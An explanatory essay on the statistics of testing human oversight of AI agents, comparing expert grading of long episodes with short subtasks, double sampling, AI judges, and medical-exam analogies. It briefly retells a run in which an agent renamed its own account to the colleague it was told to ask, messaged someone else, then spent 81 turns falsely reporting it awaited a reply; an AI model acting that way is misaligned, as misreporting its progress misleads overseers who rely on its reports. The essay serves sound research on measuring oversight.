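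Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, has estimated the budget for this. If a model has already been trained extensively on short material and needs only 1,000 more labels on long material, $2 million would allow $2,000 per label, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Greenblatt thought this might give good supervision of long work without any elaborate oversight method, but doubted that anyone had started doing it.

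Shlegeris and Greenblatt are both discussing labels that train a model, and much of their reasoning doesn't apply to grades that test an overseer. A model can apply what it learns from a training label to other cases, so a model that generalises well needs fewer labels. But 50 grades are still only 50 observations, with a margin of error of 13 points, however capable the model is. Greenblatt's 1,000 labels would also take 10,000 hours, 25 times the example's 400-hour budget, which would cover only 40 labels.

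The time spent on each judgement is a choice in research too, and experiments should include the amount that real overseers will get. If a company plans to give its reviewers ten hours per episode, a study that gives them half an hour per piece doesn't show what they would do with ten hours. Shlegeris suggests studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for example when they audit code for backdoors (deliberately hidden weaknesses). Such a study would need some long, expensive judgements, though they might not have to be the majority.

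### The error that more short tasks cannot remove

The case for 800 subtasks assumed that an overseer is equally accurate on short and long work. Suppose instead that the two accuracies differ by a transfer bias of *b*. A short-task study's estimate of long-episode accuracy is then off by *b* plus random error from the choice of tasks. The random error averages out to zero over many repetitions of the study, but *b* is the same every time.

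To combine them, square the total error and average it over the repetitions. The term that multiplies luck by bias disappears, because the luck averages zero, and this leaves:

mean squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is the square of the standard error, so it shrinks as the team grades more tasks, but the first term doesn't. If the sampled long episodes are typical of the ones the team cares about, only the second term applies to them.

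The 400-hour example shows how long episodes and short subtasks compare. Both the example and its budget are illustrations and don't come from any of the writers above. The example again uses p = 0.7 to calculate the sampling error for both kinds of work.

- For 50 episodes, the mean squared error is 0.21/50 = 0.0042.
- For 800 independent subtasks, it is b² + 0.21/800, or b² + 0.00026.
- The subtasks do better if b² is less than 0.0042 − 0.00026 = 0.0039, which means that b is less than 0.063.

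So the subtasks estimate accuracy better only if the bias is under about 6 percentage points. With 4,000 hours, the team could grade 500 episodes or 8,000 subtasks. The condition would then be b² < 0.00042 − 0.00003, which lowers the limit to about 2 points.

Taking the square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Expert hours | Long episodes | Subtasks, 5-point bias | Subtasks, 10-point bias | Bias at which both do equally well |
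|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.5 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| 400 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A team with only 40 hours should nearly always use subtasks, because the five long episodes it could run would give too imprecise an estimate. The more hours a team has, the less bias it can tolerate in subtasks. With a 10-point bias, going from 400 hours to 4,000 improves the subtask estimate by only about a tenth of a point.

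Similarity between subtasks from the same episode lowers the limit only modestly. If their correlation is 0.2, the 800 subtasks are equivalent to only 200 independent ones, and the limit at 400 hours drops from 6.3 points to 5.6.

The typical error also doesn't show how misleading the reported margin can be. At 400 hours and a bias of 5 points, the subtasks still give the better estimate. But the team would report a 95% margin of about 3 points, and the resulting range would include the overseer's true accuracy on long episodes in only about one study in eight. The team could not detect this problem from the subtask data.

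### When the team wants to compare two protocols

Bias shared by both protocols cancels out of a comparison, so only the difference between their biases remains. The limit is also higher because a gap is harder to measure than a single protocol's result. Suppose the team tests each protocol on a separate half of the sample, again with 400 hours. The variance of the gap is 2 × 0.21/25 = 0.0168 with episodes and 2 × 0.21/400 = 0.00105 with subtasks. Subtasks do better if the square of the remaining bias is less than the difference between these variances, 0.01575, so the limit is about 12.5 points. With 4,000 hours, it would be about 4 points.

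This makes short tasks much easier to defend for comparing protocols than for estimating accuracy. They lose some of that advantage if the team tests both protocols on every item, which is otherwise the better design. Pairing also makes the long-episode comparison more precise, so when exactly one protocol is right on 20% of items, the limit at 400 hours is again about 6 points.

A smaller typical error doesn't guarantee a better choice of protocol. If review with AI critiques beats unaided review by 5 points on subtasks but loses by 5 points on whole episodes, the remaining bias is 10 points. That is within the 12.5-point limit, so the subtask study has the smaller typical error. Yet with separate halves, it would favour the wrong protocol about 94% of the time, compared with about 35% for the episode study.

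If critiques were instead ahead by 15 points on subtasks and 5 on episodes, the bias would still be 10 points, but the subtask study would almost always favour the right protocol, while the episode study would still be wrong about 35% of the time. Short tasks can exaggerate a protocol's advantage without much affecting which protocol is chosen, as long as the same one is ahead on both subtasks and episodes.

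A reversal is plausible. A list of objections may help someone checking one page, but if the list for a six-day project buries the fatal objection among dozens of small ones, as the AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study tended to, the reviewer could spend the available hours on the wrong problems. The team would have to grade some long episodes to find out whether that happens to human reviewers.

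## Splitting the budget between short grades and long ones

A team can split its expert hours between short grades and long ones. The expert grades a single half-hour piece from each of many episodes, and also grades a few of the same episodes in full. The team can then use the full grades to estimate how far off the short ones are and correct the rest.

### Double sampling

Survey statisticians call this *double sampling* or *two-phase sampling*, and Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* has a chapter on it. It suits surveys in which accurate measurements take much more time or money than rough ones, such as surveys of plant weight on grassland. Ahmed and Bonham (1982), in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, estimated that clipping and weighing a plot took ten times as long as judging its weight by eye. Using their program, they calculated that the optimum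 for five kinds of plant, with a standard error of about 10% of each mean, was to judge 672 plots by eye and clip 99.

Applied to oversight, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample of *N* episodes and pick one piece from each. The overseer judges the piece, the expert grades it, and the team records whether they agree.
2. Draw *n* of those episodes at random. The overseer now judges each of them whole, and the expert grades it in full.
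3. In these *n* episodes, work out how being right about the piece relates to being right about the whole.
4. Use that relationship to estimate accuracy on whole episodes from all *N* pieces.

In an invented example, experts spend 400 hours grading 160 pieces at half an hour each and 40 full episodes at eight hours each. The overseer is right on 80% of the 160 pieces. Among the 40 episodes with full grades, the overseer is right about the piece in 30 and about the whole in 26. The overseer is right about the whole in 24 of the 30 episodes where it got the piece right (80%), but in only 2 of the other 10 (20%).

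The 40 full grades alone give an accuracy of 65%. But the overseer got 75% of the pieces right in those 40 episodes, compared with 80% in the whole sample, so the 40 were slightly harder than average. The *regression estimator* adjusts for this:

estimate = (mean of full scores) + *b* × (mean of all short scores − mean of short scores in the subsample)

The slope *b* is the difference between 80% and 20%, or 0.6. The estimate is therefore 65 + 0.6 × (80 − 75) = 68%. Reporting the short-task figure of 80% would have been 12 points too high.

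The correction depends on drawing the *n* episodes at random, or at least with known probabilities. Brus's textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* describes a European land survey in which researchers measured soil properties at about 22,000 of its sites. They had not chosen those sites with known probabilities, so this kind of correction was impossible. An expert who fully grades whichever episodes look interesting creates the same problem. A team can still grade more of the suspicious episodes if it fixes the proportions in advance and weights the results accordingly.

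The expert should also grade the piece before reading the rest of the episode. Otherwise the short grades in the subsample will reflect knowledge that the other short grades don't, and short grades will look like better predictors than they are.

### When splitting beats full grading

How much the short grades help depends on the *episode-level correlation*, ρ, which is how closely the short-task score of an episode tracks the full expert grade of that same episode. In an oversight study both scores record whether the overseer was right. (The intraclass correlation earlier, also written ρ, compared two pieces of one episode.) If σ² is the variance of the full score from episode to episode, the variance of the regression estimator is approximately

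σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²σ²/N

The short scores predict a share ρ² of the variation in full scores, and all *N* episodes help to average out that share. Only the *n* full grades can average out the remaining 1 − ρ². The short grades therefore contribute nothing when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 they make the estimate as precise as it would be with *N* full grades.

With *C* expert hours, 8n + 0.5N = C. The variance is lowest when N/n = 4ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where the 4 is the square root of the 16-to-1 cost ratio. Full grading alone would give a variance of 8σ²/C, and the best split multiplies that by

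(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ/4)²

This is below 1 only if ρ exceeds 8/17, or about 0.47. Below that, the hours spent on short grades would do more good as full grades. For the 400-hour budget and an overseer who is right 70% of the time, the best splits are roughly:

| ρ | Full grades | Short grades | Variance, relative to 50 full grades | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 44 | 94 | 100% | 12.7 |
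| 0.6 | 42 | 126 | 90% | 12.1 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 200 | 64% | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 272 | 44% | 8.4 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 346 | 30% | 7.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.8, which is high for two judgements of complicated work, narrows the margin only from 13 points to 10. The 800 subtasks had a margin of 3 points, but that margin didn't include transfer bias, which the split estimate can account for. At ρ = 0.8, subtasks alone still give a smaller typical error than the split if their bias is under about 5 points.

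Nobody knows what ρ would be for real episodes, but a simple model links it to the earlier discussion of clustering. Suppose the full score were the average of the scores on 16 pieces. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, one piece would have a correlation of 0.5 with the full score, barely enough to justify splitting. Raising that correlation to 0.8 would take an intraclass correlation of about 0.6. Resemblance between pieces therefore helps the correction work, even though it makes a short-only study less precise. A real full grade isn't an average, and one fatal mistake in a piece that nobody sampled can decide it, which would make ρ lower.

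The time each short grade takes also matters. If the expert needs another half hour to learn the background of each piece, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.63. At two hours per piece, it is 0.8.

The split also needs more episodes. At ρ = 0.8, the team has to run the agent 200 times, compared with 50 for full grading alone. In return, 400 expert hours give the same precision as 625 hours of full grading. If each run cost about $1,000, as the App Store one did, the 150 additional runs would cost $150,000 and save 225 expert hours, or nearly $670 per hour saved. The split looks much better for a team that already has hundreds of logged episodes from ordinary use.

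### Estimating the correlation from few pairs

The team can learn ρ only from episodes that have both grades, which take the most expert time. With ten such pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.95. Those ten pairs take 85 hours, more than a fifth of the budget, and the interval still includes values at which splitting the budget would be a mistake. With 37 pairs and the same measured correlation, the interval is 0.64 to 0.89, so splitting could reduce variance by anywhere from about 14% to 54%. These intervals are only rough for yes-or-no scores, and they are less reliable still when the overseer is very accurate. An overseer who is right 95% of the time would make about two mistakes in 37 episodes, which is too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

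Ahmed and Bonham similarly warned that too few direct measurements make the relationship between the two kinds of measurement unreliable. The estimate may be more reliable than its margin of error. Clason and Southward (1992), in *A Comparison of Double Sampling Regression Estimators*, simulated plant surveys with 128 cheap measurements and only 16 expensive ones. Cochran's estimator stayed approximately unbiased, but of two published formulas for its variance, one tended to give large values when the other gave small ones.

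A wrong guess about ρ widens the margin only modestly. If the team plans for 0.8 and ρ is actually 0.4, the variance is about 16% higher than with full grading alone, and the margin is only a point wider. Even if the short grades are useless, the margin is 15 points instead of 13. That is a reasonable risk for a team with episodes to spare, especially since the pairs also let it estimate the transfer bias. With 37 pairs and ρ = 0.8, the margin on that estimate is about 9 points, small enough to detect a large bias but not a 5-point one.

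*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for an AI judge's errors may not work equally well for both. The same could be true of two oversight protocols, so the team should try both protocols on every episode that the expert grades in full and estimate a separate correction for each. This takes more of the overseers' time but no more of the expert's. The relevant correlation is then between the difference in the protocols' scores on a piece and the difference in their scores on the whole episode. It could be low even if each protocol's scores on pieces predict its own score on the whole episode well.

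### Prediction-powered inference and its limits

Machine-learning researchers use a close relative of double sampling called *prediction-powered inference*, usually with an AI model as the judge. The basic version takes the judge's average score on a large sample, then adds the average of true score minus judged score in a small sample that has both. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, identifies this as the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. A tuned version, which corresponds to the regression estimator, gives the judge less weight when its scores predict the true ones poorly. In the invented example above, it also gives 68%.

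Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that even with unlimited free judgements, such a method can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judged and true scores. They also proved that no other unbiased method does better when both scores are yes-or-no and the researchers choose the labelled items uniformly at random.

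They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, adding the judge's grades can at most double the effective number of true labels. A developer testing its strongest model is usually in this situation, because the new model is better at its task than the judge is at judging it.

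In their experiments, the gain was mostly below the limit. They calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU, and for GPT-4 judging chatbot answers on MT-Bench, a set of prompts for which experts had compared the responses. With yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judged model was about as good as the judge or better. The measured gains depend on the models used, which are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

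The limit can be avoided when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the limit from a factor of two to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also considered sampling different groups of items at different rates, but found that adding a judge to such a design still rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

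The result covers any cheap score, including a grade for one piece of an episode. In an oversight study, the overseer replaces the evaluated model. The limit applies if the overseer's results on the piece and the whole episode match no more often than the overseer is right about whole episodes. In the invented example, the results match in 32 of the 40 episodes, or 80%, and the overseer is right about 65% of the episodes, so the limit doesn't apply. For an overseer who is right 95% of the time, it applies unless the results match in more than 95% of episodes. When the limit applies, ρ is at most 0.71, and at the costs assumed here the best split cuts the variance by at most 22%. Short grades are therefore likely to help least with the most reliable overseers, where teams need the largest samples.

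High agreement doesn't show that the correlation is useful either. If an overseer is right about 95% of pieces and 95% of whole episodes, but the mistakes are unrelated, the two results agree about 90% of the time and ρ is zero.

Skipping the correction can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge grading a set of models that all correctly answer every question the judge gets right. A better model's additional correct answers are then all on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them as errors and ranks the better models lower. In a real test, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, yet using its answers as the key badly misordered the top ten models. An oversight team that replaces its expert with an AI judge could choose the wrong protocol for the same reason. If review with critiques finds real faults that the judge misses, the judge will count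 them as false alarms.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a mixed budget without this kind of correction. Human experts scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness, because its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with the calibrated model. Using the same 15 scores to correct the labels afterwards would not fully solve the problem. Riaño explains that a flexible model's errors will look smaller than they are if the data used to correct it are the same data it was fitted to, so the reported margin of error is too narrow. Keeping some expert grades out of the calibration avoids this, though with only 15 grades, few can be held out.

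### An older experiment on training labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar trade-off for training labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They adopted Shlegeris's view of oversight as a cost problem and asked how to divide a labelling budget between good labels and cheap ones.

The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. Correct answers served as the high-quality labels, at a fictitious price of $1 each. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced weak labels at $0.10. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on weak labels and then on high-quality ones, and varied the mix. Averaged over five tasks, the results fell into three regimes:

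- **Quantity-dominant**, at budgets up to $64: weak labels alone worked best, because even they were too few to finish training the model.
- **Mixed**, from $256 to $512: the team could afford enough weak labels but not enough good ones, and a combination beat either alone.
- **Quality-dominant**, from about $1,024: good labels alone worked best.

The thresholds depend on the tasks. In a separate comparison on three of the tasks, the best mix contained 90% weak labels at a budget of $257, 30% at $1,025, and none at $4,097. The thresholds also depend on model size. In a test on MMLU, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with so few good examples that the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

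These older results come from training small models on short questions, and the dollar figures can't be used to estimate what experts charge. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Ye and Benton studied the related problem of training with few expert grades, using newer models and longer texts.

The regimes don't carry over directly to testing an overseer. Further labels can eventually do little to improve a model, but every additional grade makes an estimate of accuracy more precise. In the double-sampling formula, the best ratio of short to full grades depends on ρ and on how long each type of grade takes, so it is the same for 400 hours as for 4,000. At very small budgets, however, short grades alone are again the better choice. With 40 hours, the best split at ρ = 0.8 would include fewer than four full grades, far too few to estimate a correction.

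### Long episodes first and last

Double sampling requires the team to know what it wants to measure. The team can instead split the budget by stage of research. It first studies a few long episodes to find out what goes wrong, then writes many short tasks to measure how often overseers catch those faults, and finally returns to long episodes to check that the results hold. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open-world evaluations should guide new benchmarks, which covers the first two stages.

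With 400 hours, the team might grade 10 long episodes, then 480 short tasks, then 10 more long episodes. If the first 10 included an invented phone number like the one in the App Store study, the team could write dozens of short cases containing made-up details and measure how often reviewers notice them, with and without AI critiques. Waiting for the same fault to appear in enough long episodes would take far longer.

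The plan depends on which faults appear in the first ten episodes. A fault that occurs in 20% of episodes has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in those ten. The chance is 40% for a fault in 5% of episodes and about 10% for one in 1%. If a fault doesn't appear, or the expert fails to recognise it, nobody writes a short task for it, so none of the 480 grades in the middle cover it. The expert may still find it in the last ten episodes, but by then no hours are left to measure how often reviewers miss it. Even over both long stages, a fault that occurs in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of never appearing.

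Some faults will also not fit into a short task. For example, an agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study cut its exploration short. A half-hour exercise could describe how this happened, but the description would then reveal the fact that a reviewer of the whole episode has to notice.

Ten episodes are also a weak final check. If short tasks put an overseer's accuracy at 90% but its true accuracy on long episodes is 80%, it will still get at least nine of the ten right 38% of the time. The team can draw these episodes at random and have the expert also grade a short piece of each, giving it ten pairs of grades towards an estimate of ρ. It could also move some hours from the middle stage to more long episodes, though it would then measure the known faults less precisely.

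## What medical examinations show about long cases and short ones

Medical schools have been choosing between long and short tests for about half a century, and they have measured the results. The student or trainee doctor corresponds to the overseer, and the examiner to the expert who grades. The schools' records are a good check on the claim that many short items give more precision per hour than a few long ones.

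### From one patient to a circuit of stations

In the traditional *long case*, a candidate spends 30 to 60 minutes with one real patient, taking a history and doing a physical examination, usually with no examiner in the room. The candidate then presents the findings to one or more examiners and answers their questions. Medical schools have used the format for over 150 years, and *Perceived educational impact of the medical student long case* says it remains a cornerstone of assessment in Australasia.

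The long case is attractive because it resembles the job. Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues (2009), in *The long case and its modifications*, reviewed 18 articles and found that its main advantage was showing how a candidate deals with a whole patient, from the first question to the treatment plan. The main disadvantage was that one patient covers very little of medicine. Candidates also drew different patients, some much harder than others, and examiners could disagree widely about the same candidate. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, recounts that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States gave up its clinical oral examination because examiners' marks correlated poorly.

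The usual replacement is the *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in Dundee in the 1970s. Candidates rotate through a circuit of stations, usually spending five to ten minutes at each. At one station they might take a history from a patient with angina, and at another interpret a heart tracing. Everyone does the same tasks, and one or two examiners at each station mark the candidates on a structured sheet. The Royal College of Psychiatrists completed its switch to the OSCE in 2008, with 16 stations in 160 minutes.

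### Why one case says little about the next

Harden's generation mostly blamed the examiners for unreliable marks and hoped standard tasks and checklists would solve the problem. Checklists did make examiners more consistent, but Newble reports that later research found a much larger source of error, which examiners call *case specificity*. How well someone does on one case is a poor guide to how well they will do on another, even a similar one, so a doctor who does very well on a multiple sclerosis case may still miss a prostate cancer.

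To measure the problem, researchers use a *reliability coefficient*, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in candidates' scores that comes from real differences between the candidates. If V is the variance of their true ability, E is the variance of the error on one case, and each candidate takes n cases,

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

High-stakes examinations usually aim for at least 0.8.

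Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia*, studied an exam in which each candidate sees two intensive-care patients for 20 minutes each, and a different pair of examiners marks each performance. Across 592 cases, the two examiners in a pair agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), but a candidate's scores on the two patients were only weakly correlated (0.30). Differences between cases accounted for 63% of the variance in marks, differences between candidates for 25%, and differences between examiners for 3.5%.

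The overall reliability was 0.42, and Hoffman and colleagues calculated that reaching the usual target of 0.8 would take 11 cases. In their projections, using a second examiner on new cases gives higher reliability than having both examiners mark the same cases. Two cases with two examiners each give 0.42, while four cases with one examiner each give 0.57, for the same number of examiner sittings. An oversight team with expert hours to spare should probably use most of them on new episodes rather than second opinions, though it would still need some second opinions to find out whether its experts agree. The figure of 0.91 may be too high, because the examiners discussed each candidate before recording their final marks.

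Because candidates saw different patients, the 63% includes both how hard each patient was and how well that patient suited the candidate. If every overseer judges the same episodes, difficulty affects them all alike, and only the fit between overseer and episode remains.

Case specificity doesn't disappear with experience. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found it among qualified anaesthetists handling realistic simulated emergencies. Its cause is more disputed. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether some of it is measurement error, since clinical skill is hard to define and measure precisely.

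Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) questioned whether the case is the right unit. In an examination with several questions per case, about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case. Reliability ranged from 0.54 with one question per case to 0.58 with two or three. By their figures, only about 15% of the variation in which material suited which candidate came from the case as a whole. That is roughly comparable to an intraclass correlation of 0.15, a little below the 0.2 assumed earlier for subtasks cut from one episode. If agent work behaved the same way, taking two or three pieces from each episode would waste little expert time. But pieces of a software project may resemble each other more than exam questions do, because one early mistake can affect all of them.

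### Reliability per hour of testing

If the number of cases matters so much, short stations should easily beat long cases. The best-known comparison does not show that. van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected reliability estimates for several formats and expressed them by testing time:

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
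| Short oral follow-up to an observed patient encounter | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Patient management problem | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Short written case | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

(A *patient management problem* is a simulated patient whom the candidate works through step by step.)

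Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading the figures too strictly, because each row rests on a single study and the studies had different designs. They use the table to argue that every format needs several hours and that the standardised ones have no special advantage. They think the OSCE became more reliable than earlier examinations mainly because it sampled more cases and examiners, and much less because it was standardised.

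A further warning about the long-case row comes from *Standardized or real patients to test clinical competence?* (Wass, Jones and van der Vleuten, 2001), which compared long cases with an OSCE in one medical school's final examination. Each of 214 candidates took the OSCE and interviewed two real patients. An examiner watched each 14-minute interview and then heard a seven-minute presentation. Ten such cases, lasting three and a half hours in all, had a projected reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the same candidates' OSCE. The researchers concluded that long cases were "no worse and no better" than OSCEs.

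No candidate took ten cases. These "long" cases lasted about 20 minutes each and mainly tested history-taking. The formula above gives a reliability of about 0.34 for one case and 0.61 for three. Three cases take about an hour, so the table's 0.60 almost certainly describes three short patient encounters rather than an hour with one patient.

A single full-length case is much less reliable. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice for a summative examination* (Wilkinson, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2010) reports a reliability of 0.36 for the long case in the Australasian physicians' examination, and Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.38 for the same college's long case with two examiners. *The long case: the case against its revival* (Burn and Brittlebank, 2013) cites an estimate of 0.24. According to Ponnamperuma and colleagues, a 2008 study of postgraduate examinations found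 that a candidate would need five or six cases of 85 minutes to reach 0.8, or seven to eight and a half hours of testing.

The long case looks better if only the examiners' time counts, because the candidate spends 60 of the 85 minutes alone with the patient. Six cases take a candidate eight and a half hours and each examiner two and a half.

The medical evidence supports taking many cases, which in practice means keeping each one fairly short. It gives much less support to choosing five-minute tasks over 20-minute ones. Ponnamperuma and colleagues found only one study that favoured relying on a single long case. In it, Olson compared six years of marks in four subjects and concluded that one case was enough to predict a student's results, except for borderline students, who needed two. The reviewers objected that borderline students are the ones examiners most need to judge correctly. An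 oversight team has a similar problem when two protocols perform about equally well, since a few episodes may reveal a large gap but won't reveal a small one.

### The case for the OSCE

Burn and Brittlebank, who both held posts at the Royal College of Psychiatrists, defended its short-station examination as broad and practical as well as reliable. It is difficult to find enough willing patients to give each candidate several long cases. Short stations with actors can cover many more skills, including conversations about bereavement or terminal illness that might distress a real patient. The college's examination reached a reliability of 0.80 or more on two days of its latest sitting.

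*The validity and reliability of the sixth-year internal medical examination* reports that the clinical examination at King Abdulaziz University had an internal consistency (a measure of how well its parts agree) of 0.44 in 2012, when it used long and short cases, and 0.71 the following year, when it used an OSCE. Different students took the examination each year, so the format may not explain the whole increase.

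Short stations still don't guarantee reliable results. Marwaha (2011), in *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical Assessment of Skills and Competencies (CASC)*, found reliability coefficients from 0.4 to 0.85, mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and wrote that OSCEs usually need at least four hours to be reliable. One surgical examination had a coefficient above 0.8 in three hours, but it used 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each, and Marwaha questioned how deeply examiners could test a surgeon in that time.

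### What gets lost when a skill is broken into steps

A reliable test ranks people consistently, but it may rank them on the wrong thing. The patient management problem is the classic example. Its designers wanted to test clinical reasoning, so they divided a case into isolated steps and scored what the candidate did at each. But the scores were poor at distinguishing levels of expertise. In some studies, candidates with intermediate experience scored higher than experts (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020, *A history of assessment in medical education*). A likely reason is that experts lose marks for skipping steps that less experienced doctors need.

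More hours of testing wouldn't have stopped the patient management problem from favouring intermediates over experts. Its reliability rises from 0.36 after one hour to 0.82 after eight, but the longer test would still rank experts too low, only more consistently. This is the medical version of transfer bias. The low one-hour reliability is a separate weakness, and splitting the case into steps may not be the cause, since the short written cases in the same table were slightly less reliable.

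OSCE checklists can go wrong in a similar way. Newble warns that they may include whatever is easy to define and leave out things that matter more. An examiner's overall rating can be at least as reliable as a checklist, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth think such ratings reflect expertise more faithfully. This gives an oversight team reason to ask the expert whether a reviewer reached the right verdict on a piece of work, and to be wary of scoring reviewers on how many listed faults they found. A protocol that produces long lists of objections could raise the number of faults found without improving anyone's verdicts.

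Michael, Rao and Goel (2013), in *The long case: a case for revival?*, thought the psychiatrists' examination had the same problem on a larger scale. Psychiatrists normally do hour-long assessments in which they have to build an explanation of the whole case, and a set of ten-minute tasks may never require one. Michael and colleagues also believed that trainees had begun to practise only what fits into ten minutes and had become unwilling or unable to present whole cases, though they call this last observation anecdotal. They proposed six to eight stations of 20 to 30 minutes, some linked so that candidates would explain the patient they had just assessed.

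There is a little evidence that linking stations can work. *Modification of an OSCE format to enhance patient continuity* describes a pilot in which several stations followed the same patient, and projects that four such scenarios would reach a reliability of 0.80. In agent work, the expert could grade two or three connected stretches of one episode, including a late one that depends on an early decision. This would keep some of the history that is lost when a single subtask is cut from the episode, and would take far less expert time than grading the whole episode.

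Changing the format of a question seems to do less harm than changing its content. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report extremely high correlations between multiple-choice and open-ended questions on similar material, and a written test of clinical skills predicted OSCE results surprisingly well. This is mildly encouraging for subtasks cut from real episodes, which keep the original material, but less so for standalone tasks on a different subject.

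### Where the comparison fails

Most of the oversight studies discussed here compare protocols rather than rank people as examinations do, so a reliability coefficient is the wrong measure for them. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012) explains that the coefficient compares the differences between the people being tested with the error in measuring them. Suppose AI critiques raise every reviewer's accuracy by ten points. The reviewers' ranking stays the same, so the coefficient could stay the same too, even though the protocol has made a large difference. If all the reviewers were equally good, the coefficient would be zero, however precisely the team had measured their average accuracy.

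The coefficient also depends on who takes the test. If the variance in true ability among the intensive-care candidates had been half as large, the reliability of the same two cases would have been about 0.27 instead of 0.42, with no change in the measurement error. An oversight team therefore shouldn't aim for 0.8 or borrow the 11-case figure. It needs to know how much the advantage of one protocol over another varies from episode to episode. If critiques help a great deal on some episodes and do harm on others, the team will need many episodes, just as examiners need many patients. Examination statistics can't be used to estimate that variation, because the candidates all worked in the same way.

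Grading also takes more of the expert's time in an oversight study than in a medical examination. A patient in an examination has usually been diagnosed already, and the intensive-care examiners agree beforehand on the signs that a candidate should find. In an oversight study, most of the expert's job is finding out whether the agent's work is sound, which takes longer as the work gets longer. Examiners can do something else during the hour that a candidate spends with the patient, but long episodes give the expert no equivalent break.

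Medical examination cases differ from agent work most in length. Even an 85-minute case is far shorter than a day of agent work, and the 20-minute cases in Wass and colleagues' study would count as short tasks in the 400-hour example.

The medical figures suggest one adjustment to that example, which gave each long episode a single right-or-wrong verdict. A long case produces a more detailed mark, and in the physicians' examination that made it worth about two short cases (reliabilities of 0.36 for a long case and 0.21 for a short one). Wilkinson and colleagues found a smaller advantage in practice sessions (0.22 and 0.18). If detailed grading made each agent episode worth two subtasks, 50 episodes would provide as much information as 100 subtasks. The same hours would still cover 800 subtasks, so the argument for long episodes must depend on what short tasks leave out.

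## Does an agent's success on short stages predict its success on the whole task?

What short tasks leave out depends partly on why agents fail at long ones. If an agent fails at long tasks only because it has more chances to make its usual mistakes, reviewers can learn about those mistakes from short subtasks. If long tasks also produce errors that their subtasks don't, reviewers trained or tested on subtasks won't see those errors. Studies of agents show what reviewers would have to catch, though they don't measure how well people review.

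*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only part of the wait could not know that the agent had never asked Alex Turner.

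In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In an episode cut into 16 pieces, that point falls in the third, so the 13 later pieces may depend on the error. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. These figures are tentative because an AI model did all the annotation without a human check, and most of the runs lasted only dozens of steps or fewer.

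### Predicting the whole from its stages

A low success rate on long tasks is not in itself a sign of a new kind of failure, because every extra stage is another chance to slip. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out whether anything else is going on:

1. Divide the task into stages, each with a definite test of whether the agent has completed it.
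2. Start the agent at each stage with all the earlier stages correctly done, and measure how often it succeeds. For stage *i*, call this conditional success rate *q*ᵢ.
3. Multiply the rates to predict success on the whole task. This is the *product baseline*.
4. Let the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, do the whole task without interruption, and compare.

For a task with *n* stages, all of them required,

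expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

horizon residual = log(expected success / observed success)

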